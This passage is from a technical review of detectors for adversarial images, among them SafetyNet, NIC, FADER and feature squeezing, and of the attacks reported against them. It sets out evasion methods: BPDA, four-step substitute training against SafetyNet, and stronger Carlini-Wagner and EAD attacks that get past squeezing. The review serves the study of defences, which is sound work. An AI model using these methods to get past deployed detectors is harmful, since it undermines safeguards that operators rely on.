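Suppose four units output 0, 2.3, 0.4 and 5.1, and the threshold is 1, so the code is 0101. If an attack raises the third output to 0.9, the code stays the same, but if it raises the output to 1.1, the code becomes 0111.

The Hamming distance between two binary codes is the number of positions in which they differ. In a network with one hidden layer and thresholds at zero, each unit switches at a flat surface in the input space, and the Hamming distance between two inputs' codes is the number of these surfaces that separate the inputs (*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, 2026). For deeper networks, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes "space folding", in which inputs that are far apart have similar patterns, and cites cases where the Hamming distance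 from a starting input fell as a second input moved further away. An attacked image therefore does not have to stay close to a benign one to have a similar code.

### Comparing codes with a Gaussian kernel

The comparison uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that keeps some of its training examples and scores a new input by its weighted similarity to them. For a code c, the score is

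f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Each cᵢ is a stored code, and yᵢ is +1 if that code came from an attacked image and −1 if it came from a benign one. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The exponential is a Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function (RBF). It equals 1 for identical codes and falls towards zero as they differ more, at a rate set by σ.

For binary codes, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is the number of bits that differ. With σ = 1, codes that differ in one bit have a similarity of exp(−1/2) = 0.61. The similarity falls to exp(−2) = 0.14 when four bits differ and to exp(−10) = 0.00005 when 20 bits differ.

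An attacker who wants to change the score needs its gradient with respect to the pixels x, which by the chain rule is

∇ₓf = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ · exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) · (cᵢ − c)/σ² · ∂c/∂x

The last factor is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the pixels usually moves no output across a threshold. Even if the attacker replaces the thresholds with smooth functions, the exponential is tiny unless c is already close to a stored code. Correcting one of four differing bits raises the similarity from 0.14 to 0.22, which a search can detect, but correcting one of 20 raises it only from 0.00005 to 0.00007.

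The example exaggerates how much a working detector can gain from a narrow kernel. VGG19's fc7 layer has 4,096 units, and benign images may well differ in hundreds of them. If the typical difference were 400 bits, σ = 1 would make every new image, benign or attacked, look unlike every stored code, and all scores would equal b. A σ of about 14 would raise the similarity to 0.36 but would also give the kernel a slope that an attacker could use. Lu and colleagues do not state their σ. A detector that recognises new benign images cannot have a very narrow kernel, so much of the protection must come from the thresholds.

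### Rejecting unsure predictions

Lu and colleagues observed that adversarial examples with high confidence in the wrong label tended to have more abnormal activation patterns, while those that had barely crossed the decision boundary were harder to detect. They therefore added a second rule that divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejects the image if the ratio is too large. An image with a 60% probability of "dog" and 15% of "cat" has a ratio of 0.25, which was the limit on CIFAR-10. The limit was 0.5 on ImageNet, which has many similar classes.

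The rule rejected 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 11.0% of clean ImageNet images. These rejections add to the detector's false alarms, except when both would reject the same image.

High confidence is not a reliable sign of an odd pattern in general. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports results for a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's neighbours are spread around it. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know it existed.

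### Results against unaware and informed attackers

Against attackers unaware of the detector, SafetyNet performed about as well as the sub-network of Metzen and colleagues when the training and test attacks were the same. When both detectors had been trained only on an L-infinity attack, SafetyNet was better at detecting other attacks. Lu and colleagues credit the thresholds, which discard fine detail that would otherwise interfere with the SVM. DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect on ImageNet, probably because, with a thousand classes, many decision boundaries lie close to any image. The attack was much weaker when it had to push the correct label out of the classifier's top five.

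To test the system against informed attackers, Lu and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector together. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the classifier mislabelled and the system accepted, so lower is better for the defender. "Rule" means the confidence rule, and "DeepFool top-5" is the harder version of the attack.

| Data set | Attack | SafetyNet | SafetyNet + rule | Sub-network | Sub-network + rule |
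|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 22.0 | 8.3 | 96.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 25.2 | 23.2 | 70.5 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 26.4 | 15.1 | 36.4 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 13.0 | 8.3 | 21.3 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 45.3 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
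| ImageNet | DeepFool top-5 | 30.1 | 15.5 | 42.2 | 22.0 |

SafetyNet had the lower figure in every ImageNet comparison. On CIFAR-10, the detector sub-network did better against the L2 attack without the rule, and against FGSM with and without it.

The widest gap, 22.0% against 96.2% under DeepFool, is probably weak evidence about informed attackers. In the more detailed results, the classifier mislabelled 96.24% of the DeepFool images in both tests, the mean confidence matched to within 0.01 points, and the confidence rule rejected 63.22% in both. This suggests that DeepFool produced the same images whichever detector was in place, and so did not try to evade either. The sub-network flagged none of these images, which is surprising because Metzen and colleagues' detector did fairly well on DeepFool images even after training on BIM. Lu and colleagues do not say which attack they used to train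 the sub-network for this comparison.

The other attacks did respond to the detector, but they often failed to fool the classifier. Under the L2 attack on SafetyNet, the classifier still labelled 70% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. SafetyNet without the rule missed 63% of the images that the classifier got wrong, compared with 31% for the sub-network in its own test. SafetyNet's low overall figure therefore came mostly from attacks that didn't change the label. It may be hard to change the label while keeping a normal code, or the attack may have weighted the two goals badly. Lu and colleagues don't give the size of the distortions with these results, which makes it harder to tell.

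The rule's effect supports the idea that SafetyNet constrains the attacker. On CIFAR-10, L0 and L2 attacks against the sub-network reached mean confidences of 96% and 97%, about the same as benign images, and the rule rejected only 4% and 6% of the attacked images. Against SafetyNet, the same attacks reached 74% and 69%, and the rule rejected 44% and 54%. However, the share of images that fooled the classifier is identical with and without the rule, so Lu and colleagues appear to have applied the rule afterwards to the same attacked images. An attacker who knew about the rule would aim for higher confidence, which the Carlini-Wagner attack can do by raising κ.

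### The smoothed attack and SceneProof

To give the attacker a usable gradient, Lu and colleagues replaced each threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, and widened the kernel by increasing σ. The attacker then searched for an image to fool this smoothed copy of the system. More smoothing makes the search easier but makes the copy less like the real detector, so an image that evades the copy may still fail against the original.

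The SafetyNet paper introduces SceneProof, a system that checks whether a photograph shows a real scene, and tests this attack on it. The camera records a depth map along with the picture, and a VGG19 classifier judges whether the two are consistent. The idea is that people can easily edit a photograph but would struggle to edit its depth map to match. The fakes included pictures with swapped depth maps, pictures with inserted objects, and pictures whose depth values another program had estimated. The attacker could change only the depth map.

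The table below covers 3,200 test images and gives the percentage of each kind that received the wrong label and got past the detector. The transfer attack uses images made on a ResNet that Lu and colleagues had fine-tuned on adversarial examples.

| Error | Attack | No detector | Sub-network | SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake labelled real | none | 16.3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Fake labelled real | informed, gradient-based | 32.8 | 26.3 | 16.3 |
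| Fake labelled real | transfer from ResNet | 15.6 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Real labelled fake | none | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Real labelled fake | informed, gradient-based | 55.3 | 21.9 | 3.7 |
| Real labelled fake | transfer from ResNet | 40.3 | 31.3 | 27.2 |

SceneProof mainly has to keep fakes from passing as real, and the informed attack raised SafetyNet's error on this task from 9.7% to 16.3%. But the attack was weak even without a detector to evade, perhaps partly because it was restricted to the depth map. It got only 32.8% of the fakes labelled real, up from 16.3% with no attack. SafetyNet also rejected 9.4% of the genuine images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

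### Regions of input space without training data

Lu and colleagues also propose a theoretical explanation for why adversarial examples exist and why their codes look odd. The ReLUs divide the input space into cells, and the network is linear within each cell. There are vastly more cells than training images, so nearly all cells contain no training images. Training does little to constrain what the network computes in these empty cells, and some units may take very large values there. Lu and colleagues call a group of such cells a p-domain if natural images almost never fall in it.

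A ReLU network can certainly represent a p-domain. Three units are enough to make a bump of height 1 that is zero outside a narrow interval:

φ(x) = (1/ε) · [ReLU(x − s + ε) − 2·ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(x − s − ε)]

At x = s, only the first term is positive, and φ = 1. At x = s + ε, the terms are 2ε, −2ε and 0, and φ = 0. Here ε is the half-width of the bump, not the attacker's budget. A network can confine a large value to a small box by adding bumps along several input directions and passing the sum through another ReLU.

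Natural images almost never land in such a box, so it doesn't lower test accuracy. This would explain how a network can generalise well and still be easy to attack. An attacker can follow the gradient into a nearby p-domain and use the large values there to change the label. On the way, the image crosses many cell boundaries, each of which switches a unit on or off, and it ends up with an unusual code. The construction proves that p-domains are possible, but not that ordinary training creates them or that attacks rely on them.

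Lu and colleagues also argue that SafetyNet is hard to attack because finding an image with a particular code is intractable. If one bit of the code depends on a unit with two separate bumps, the images that give that bit the right value form two disconnected regions, so the search problem is not convex. But finding an adversarial example for an ordinary deep network is not a convex problem either, and gradient methods solve it routinely. The attacker also doesn't need to match a particular code, since any code that the SVM scores as benign is enough.

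### Gradient masking

Lu and colleagues describe their method as a form of "gradient obfuscation" and report that it is quite robust. A few months later Athalye and colleagues gave reasons to distrust this kind of protection. When gradient masking follows necessarily from a defence's design, they call the result obfuscated gradients and distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients come from operations with no correct derivative, such as thresholds.
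- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 conference that claimed to withstand fully informed attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. SafetyNet was not among the nine, but its thresholds shatter gradients, which is one form of obfuscation.

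Their attack on thresholds is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the forward pass through the real defence, thresholds included, so the attacker always knows the true output for the current image. For the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it replaces the thresholds with a similar smooth function. This approximation makes each step slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter less than the general direction.

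Among the nine defences, thermometer encoding most resembles SafetyNet's codes, although it discretises pixel values rather than hidden-layer activations. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The inventors' attack left a CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget. With adversarial training added, accuracy was 80% under the inventors' attack but 30% under BPDA, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

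Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes was often far less effective than BPDA, and in one case completely ineffective. The attack on SafetyNet that Lu and colleagues describe smooths the whole objective, so its forward pass did not reflect the real detector either. We would therefore expect the attack to fail even if the detector were easy to evade.

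Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking, including attacks without access to the model outperforming attacks with full access. An informed attacker can always use a transferred image, so full access should never be a disadvantage. The SceneProof results show this symptom. Without a detector, the gradient attack got more real scenes labelled fake than the ResNet transfer did (55.3% against 40.3%). With SafetyNet the order reversed, and the transfer got 27.2% past the detector against 3.7% for the gradient attack. The sub-network shows a smaller reversal. A gradient attack that ignored SafetyNet's detector also did better than the informed one, at 5.0%. The informed attack was therefore missing adversarial examples that simpler methods had found.

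### Attacking SafetyNet through a substitute

An attacker can avoid the missing gradient altogether by training a smooth imitation of the system. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, did this to SafetyNet. Their attacker can submit images and see the classifier's logits and the detector's score, but does not know the parameters of either or which layer the detector reads. The attack has four steps:

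1. Copy the images to be attacked several times and add random noise of a different strength to each set of copies.
2. Submit the noisy copies and record the logits and detector scores.
3. Train an ordinary network to reproduce the logits, and another to reproduce the detector's scores directly from the pixels.
4. Run a Carlini-Wagner-style attack on the substitutes, and check each candidate against the real system.

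Substitutes trained with noise learn how the real outputs change around each image. On an undefended MNIST model, they gave adversarial examples with a mean L2 distortion of 1.57, compared with 3.10 for substitutes trained without noise and 1.25 for a direct attack with full access.

The SafetyNet code was not public, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the system on MNIST. They divided each output of a 2,048-unit layer into four levels at the quartiles of the positive values, and trained the SVM on Carlini-Wagner examples. They also applied the confidence rule, with its limit of 0.25. The classifier was 99.15% accurate and the detector was 95.15% accurate. For 98 of 100 test images, the attack found a version that fooled the classifier, passed the confidence rule and evaded the detector. The mean L2 distortion was 3.37, about twice that of the same method on the undefended model.

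Two older attacks that use less information from the target did much worse. One learns only from the labels that the target returns, and it never succeeded at any of four L-infinity budgets from 0.2 to 0.5. The other makes examples on several independently trained networks and sends them to the target without querying it first. It succeeded at most 17% of the time, with a mean distortion of at least 5.6. SafetyNet therefore did protect against these attackers, and an operator could keep some of that protection by returning only a label or a refusal, without any scores. The substitute attack also needs many queries, which an online service might notice. If Hashemi and colleagues followed the recipe they describe for another defence, they submitted 70,000 noisy images for training, and each attacked image could take up to 900 further checks.

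The experiment shows that the combination of thresholds, a Gaussian kernel and a confidence rule does not stop a gradient-based attacker who can see scores. It does not measure the robustness of the original ImageNet system, which used a much deeper classifier, a layer twice as wide and a thousand classes. Substitutes would be harder to train for that system. In the same paper, the attack on a CIFAR-10 defence needed four substitutes to reach 100% success. But attacks on undefended colour-image classifiers generally need far less distortion than attacks on MNIST, which would favour the attacker. The rebuilt detector may also have been weaker than the original, because Hashemi and colleagues had to choose the thresholds themselves.

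### Checking how one layer leads to the next

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, objected that SafetyNet needs adversarial examples for training. Their alternative, neural-network invariant checking, learns only from benign images and looks at several layers. It makes two kinds of check:

- A value check asks whether the outputs of one layer are typical of benign images.
- A provenance check asks whether the active units in one layer normally lead to the active units in the next.

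Ma and colleagues argue that some attacks change how strongly units respond but barely change which units are active. SafetyNet may miss these attacks because a binary code changes only when an output crosses the threshold. A four-level code might capture the difference.

Checking provenance directly would be impractical, because a single layer in one of Ma and colleagues' models had 802,816 units. They instead cut the network off after each layer, attach a new softmax layer and train only that layer to predict the class from the features at that depth. A benign picture of a bird might be classified as a bat at one layer, where the features include wings and claws, and as a bird at the next, but it is unlikely to be classified as a dog first and then a bird. For each pair of neighbouring layers, a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel learns which combinations of predictions occur in benign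 images. Other one-class SVMs do the same for the outputs of each layer, and the system combines all the scores.

NIC detected over 90% of adversarial inputs in every case across 13 models and 11 attacks, including patches and simulated dirt on the lens. The false positive rate was below 4% in most cases but reached nearly 15% on ImageNet, which would be too high for most services.

These rates are for attacks that ignored the detector. On MNIST, Ma and colleagues also designed an attack with full knowledge of it, and report that NIC forced this attacker to use 1.4 times the L2 distortion and 1,200 times the computing time. The extra distortion is a modest gain, but the extra time is weak evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue in general terms that a defence doesn't remove adversarial examples by making them slower to compute.

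### Fewer prototypes and a wider kernel

*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) reduces the computation needed to compare every input with thousands of stored examples. It builds on Neural Reject, which applies a Gaussian-kernel SVM to the continuous outputs of a late layer and rejects an image that is not close enough to any class. FADER replaces the SVM with a small network of Gaussian units. Training adjusts the position and width of each unit, whereas an SVM must take its reference points from the training images. On MNIST, this reduced the number of reference points from 736 to 10 with no loss of accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the number fell from more than 5,000 to 100, and accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.1%.

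The evaluation is more relevant to SafetyNet than the speed-up. Crecchi and colleagues treat rejection as an extra class, and their informed attacker minimises

Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′)

where s_y is the score of the correct class and the maximum runs over the wrong classes, leaving out rejection. An attack that only lowered s_y might drive the image into empty space, where the detector would reject it. This objective also pulls the image towards a genuine wrong class.

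When Crecchi and colleagues attacked a version of Neural Reject that reads three layers, the search often got stuck in the rejection region because the gradients there were close to zero. Lu and colleagues count this effect as a strength, but Crecchi and colleagues treated it as a flaw in the attack and computed the gradients from a copy of the detector with wider kernels. Against this attack, FADER was about as robust as the slower detectors, and all of them lost accuracy more gradually than an undefended network as the L2 budget grew. With larger budgets, the attacked images moved among the genuine images of another class, where a detector based on distance could no longer separate them.

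### Activation patterns in recent work

Researchers have since applied activation codes to related problems. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) groups images by the Hamming distance between their codes to check the robustness of several at once. It reports that inputs that share many features tend to have similar codes, which SafetyNet's matching also requires. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* uses activation patterns to find inputs unlike the training data. Such inputs are not designed to evade a detector, so success on them does not imply success against an informed attacker.

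Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their GraphRectify detector against attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. But GraphRectify uses continuous layer outputs, without SafetyNet's thresholds, so these tests don't establish how well activation codes would withstand BPDA.

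## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after compression

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses only the classifier's final probabilities, whereas SafetyNet and the trained detectors use its internal layers. It makes one or more simplified copies of an image, runs the classifier on the original and on each copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Simplifying a benign image should rarely change its label, since people can read a handwritten digit just as well in pure black and white. An adversarial example depends on small, precise changes to the pixels, which a simplified copy may lose.

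Feature squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no adversarial images for training. Most of its extra computation happens at test time. For colour images, the recommended version runs the classifier four times, once on the original and once on each of three squeezed copies.

### What each squeezer removes

The first squeezer reduces bit depth, which determines how many levels a pixel value can take. An ordinary image uses 8 bits, or 256 levels. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, the squeezer multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. For 4 bits the multiplier is 15, so pixel values of 0.40 and 0.42 become 6.0 and 6.3, which both round to 6 and come back as 0.40. A value of 0.44 becomes 6.6, rounds to 7 and comes back as 0.47. The squeezer therefore undoes an attack's change from 0.40 to 0.42 but enlarges a change from 0.40 to 0.44.

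If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, these two effects cancel, and rounding leaves the average shift unchanged. On photographs, bit-depth reduction therefore scrambles a perturbation more than it shrinks it. MNIST is different because most of its pixels are close to black or white. A 1-bit squeezer turns every value below 0.5 black and the rest white, so a change of 0.30 cannot flip a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80.

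Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If a 2 × 2 window holds the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0, so a lone white speck disappears. L0 attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels, produce specks like this.

Non-local means searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them. Averaging tends to cancel out noise, which differs from patch to patch, but preserves edges that the patches share.

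Xu and colleagues tested each squeezer on its own by giving the classifier only the squeezed image. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attacks in the table targeted the next class in numerical order.

| Input | No squeezing | 4-bit depth | 2 × 2 median | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15 | 21 | 38 | 27 |
| BIM | 8 | 29 | 56 | 46 |
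| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0 | 69 | 84 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0 | 84 | 87 | 84 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0 | 7 | 88 | 11 |
| Benign | 94.8 | 93.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |

On MNIST, reducing images to 1-bit depth restored the correct label for every image from the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and for none from the L0 version. Only the median filter undid the L0 attack, but it also did the most damage to benign images.

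Many other operations could serve as squeezers. Xu and colleagues suggest lossy compression such as JPEG, but they cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which JPEG compression, even at a quality of 10 out of 100, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a budget of 16 levels out of 255. Kurakin and colleagues did not measure the damage to benign images. Squeezing also has counterparts outside images. Other researchers have lowered the sampling rate of audio to block hidden voice commands, and proposed correcting the spelling of a comment before passing it to a toxicity filter.

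Squeezing alone is not a safe defence. An attacker could make an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks like a plain grey square, but 1-bit squeezing turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the predictions before and after squeezing exposes this trick, because the classifier responds differently to the grey square and the picture.

### From two predictions to a score

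Let g(x) be the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives image x. The score for one squeezer is the L1 distance between two such lists, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

score(x) = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when each puts all its probability on a different class. With several squeezers, the detector takes the highest score, because different squeezers undo different attacks and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. For a benign image, the highest score comes from the squeezer that damages the image most, so adding squeezers can cause more false alarms.

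The defender sets the threshold using only benign images, so that no more than 5% of them score above it. This gave 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives three classes the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on the original image and (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) on the squeezed copy. The score is 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.03 = 1.60, which is above 1.14, so the detector rejects the image.

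The thresholds for colour images are high because squeezing often changes the model's predictions on benign photographs. In one extreme case, reducing CIFAR-10 images to 1-bit depth, with no other squeezer, required a threshold of 1.9997 and caught only 1.3% of successful attacks.

A high threshold also lets some images pass even when squeezing changes the predicted label. If the original image gets 0.95 for a wrong class and 0.05 for the right one, and the squeezed copy gets 0.40 and 0.60, the score is 1.10. The detector accepts the wrong label even though squeezing restored the right one. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability p on the attacked image, and squeezing raises it to 1, the score is still only 2(1 − p). This is below the 1.14 threshold whenever p is above 0.43, as it can be for an image that has barely crossed the decision boundary.

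### Detection rates against unaware attackers

Xu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified test images from each data set as starting points, or seeds, and attacked them without taking the detector into account. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. The L-infinity, L2 and L0 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack were targeted, as was JSMA, an older L0 attack that changes the most influential pixels first. They ran each targeted attack twice, once with the next class as the target and once with the class the classifier rated least likely, which made eleven attacks. DeepFool produced unrecognisable images on MNIST and JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet, which left ten attacks for MNIST and nine for ImageNet.

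The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples that the best combination of squeezers detected. Where there are two figures, the first is for the next class and the second for the least likely one.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 20.8 | 43.4 |
| BIM | 97.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 |
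| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 91.5 / 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91.1 / 93.8 | 98.1 / 100 | 98.2 / 100 |
| JSMA | 100 / 100 | 83.7 / 88.5 | – |
| All attacks | 98.2 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| False positive rate | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

The MNIST detector combined 1-bit depth with a 2 × 2 median filter. The detectors for the colour data sets combined 5-bit depth, the same median filter and non-local means. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone caught 83.6% of attacks, and adding the other squeezers helped little. Combining squeezers helped more on ImageNet, where the median filter alone caught 81.6%, and on MNIST, where the best single squeezer caught 90.3%.

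These rates are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues chose the combination of squeezers that detected these attacks best, although they set the thresholds without looking at attacked images. They also set aside half of the images to choose the threshold, so each rate for a single attack comes from about 50 images. On ImageNet, the false positive rate on the other half was 8.3% instead of 5%.

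The detector also has a surprising weakness that the overall rates don't show. On CIFAR-10, it missed almost four in five successful examples from FGSM, the oldest attack and the one that needs the least computation, and nearly half of those from BIM. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes than the newer ones, while their squeezers are suited to removing small changes. This could explain the FGSM result, since FGSM's mean L2 distortion was three times that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, but it does not explain the BIM result. BIM's changes were smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack in both the L-infinity norm (0.008 against 0.012) and the L2 norm (0.37 against 0.45), yet the detector caught only 55% of the BIM examples, compared with 98% of the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity examples.

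Another possible reason is that the attacks stop at different points. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that reaches the target class with a set margin, so a slight disturbance can undo it, while BIM keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps. An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), makes the related point that the Carlini-Wagner attacks are effective because they change so little, which also makes them easy to remove by squeezing.

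Detection may also depend on whether the attack has a target class. The three untargeted attacks had the three lowest detection rates on both colour data sets. An untargeted attack can move an image to whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and squeezing may be less likely to reverse that move than a move to a class chosen in advance.

All of these failures occur because the score measures only how much the model's prediction changes when the image is squeezed. If the squeezed copy gets the same wrong label as the original with similar confidence, the score is close to 0, as it is for an ordinary photograph. The detector has no other test of whether the image is unusual or the label is correct, so it misses any perturbation whose effect survives squeezing, however large the perturbation is.

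The score also depends on how stable the classifier is. The earlier note used a single 2 × 2 median filter to detect Carlini-Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled only 78.3% of benign images correctly. The detector caught 95.3% of the attacks but also rejected 20.3% of benign images. On MNIST, where the classifier was far more accurate, it caught 99.3% of the attacks and rejected 1.7% of benign images.

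Squeezing combines easily with adversarial training. When Xu and colleagues attacked MNIST classifiers with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, adversarial training alone gave 14.8% accuracy, because the training covered only budgets up to 0.3. The 1-bit filter alone gave 87.6%, and the two together gave 94.2%. The attacker in this test did not know about the filter.

### An attack designed to survive squeezing

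An informed attacker needs an image that fools the classifier and still gets nearly the same prediction after squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) searched for such images in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, using a modified Carlini-Wagner attack on an early version of the detector. They first attacked each squeezer alone, then the combination.

To attack the combination of bit-depth reduction and median filtering, He and colleagues searched by following the gradients of two copies of the classifier at once, one given the raw image and the other the median-filtered image. They left bit-depth reduction out of the search because rounding has no useful gradient, and instead checked the intermediate images against the full detector. They restarted the search several times from random perturbations of the original image.

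This succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they attacked. The mean L2 distortions were:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter alone | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Reduced bit depth alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter was the best squeezer against unaware attackers on CIFAR-10, but it did not increase the distortion an informed attacker needed. Reducing bit depth, to 1 bit on MNIST and 3 bits on CIFAR-10, did increase it. The 0.945 distortion reported for bit-depth reduction on CIFAR-10 is probably too high. He and colleagues found images that evade the combined detector at a distortion of 0.601. Such images keep almost the same prediction after bit-depth reduction, so they normally defeat that squeezer alone as well, but the researchers missed them when they attacked it on its own.

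The attacked CIFAR-10 images had a mean score of 0.168, against 0.225 for the original images, so on average they scored as more benign than the originals.

### The reply from Xu, Evans and Qi

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it on their published MNIST detector. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and the targeted attacks succeeded on 44% for the next class and 24% for the least likely class. They attribute the difference to a better classifier and a much lower threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076.

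Xu and colleagues also object that He and colleagues' attack could change any pixel by any amount, which often produced unrecognisable or suspicious digits. He and colleagues reported a mean L2 distortion of 4.76 on MNIST, equivalent to turning about 23 pixels from black to white. When Xu and colleagues clipped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted ones on none.

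The clipped test is hard to interpret. The attack minimises L2 distance, and the largest pixel change in its successful images averaged about 0.8, so clipping at 0.3 would remove much of the perturbation that made them work. An attack designed for an L-infinity limit might do better. However, the 1-bit filter constrains such an attacker, who can flip only the pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8.

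Neither part of the reply helps much on colour images. The threshold can be low on MNIST because squeezing hardly affects a benign digit, but the CIFAR-10 threshold is almost 400 times as high. The distortion of 0.601 on CIFAR-10 is a typical change of about three levels out of 255, which a person would be unlikely to notice. Xu et al. did not run the attack on CIFAR-10 because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack code. He et al. had also left out that squeezer, so neither group tested an informed attacker against the full colour detector. BPDA, which Athalye et al. later introduced for operations without usable gradients, could be tried on both rounding and non-local means.

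As a countermeasure, Xu and colleagues proposed choosing the squeezer's settings at random for each input. When they drew the cutoff of the 1-bit filter from a normal distribution around 0.5, the three success rates fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17%, 16% and 8%. They then let the attacker optimise against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, and the rates rose to 47%, 35% and 29%. The mean L2 distortion for the untargeted attack also rose, from 2.80 to 3.63. The 29% rate is higher than the original attack's 24% against a fixed cutoff. Randomness shouldn't make the attack easier, so the original attack probably missed some adversarial examples.

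### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

An attacker can also evade feature squeezing without knowing about it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the same classifiers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues and made the attacks stronger. In the Carlini-Wagner attack they raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead, above the value of 10 used in the original tests. They also ran EAD, the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the L1 distance:

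‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + c · ℓ(x′)

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Penalising it concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. With β = 0, EAD is the same as the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The table gives the percentage of 100 images for which the untargeted attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector. It also gives the mean L2 distortion.

| Data set | κ | Carlini-Wagner success | L2 | EAD success | L2 |
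|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0 | 1.96 | 24 | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15 | 2.47 | 80 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87 | 3.59 | 97 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 0.27 | 46 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78 | 0.71 | 78 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96 | 1.42 | 94 | 1.55 |

In Sharma and Chen's test, a third of the untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples got past the CIFAR-10 detector even at κ = 10, while none of the targeted ones did. Xu and colleagues had run only targeted versions of the attack, so their original evaluation used the versions that were easiest to detect.

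The MNIST figures also cast doubt on the reply to He and colleagues. EAD with κ = 20 passed the detector on 80% of images at an L2 distortion of 2.77, while the informed attack did so on 68% at 2.80. The gap is much wider for the least likely class, where EAD with κ = 30 succeeded on 93% of images at 4.77 and the informed attack on 24% at 4.67. The two groups attacked different samples of 100 images, but that can't explain such a large difference. An informed attacker can always use an attack designed without regard to the detector, so the success rates of 68%, 44% and 24% understate how often one could succeed.

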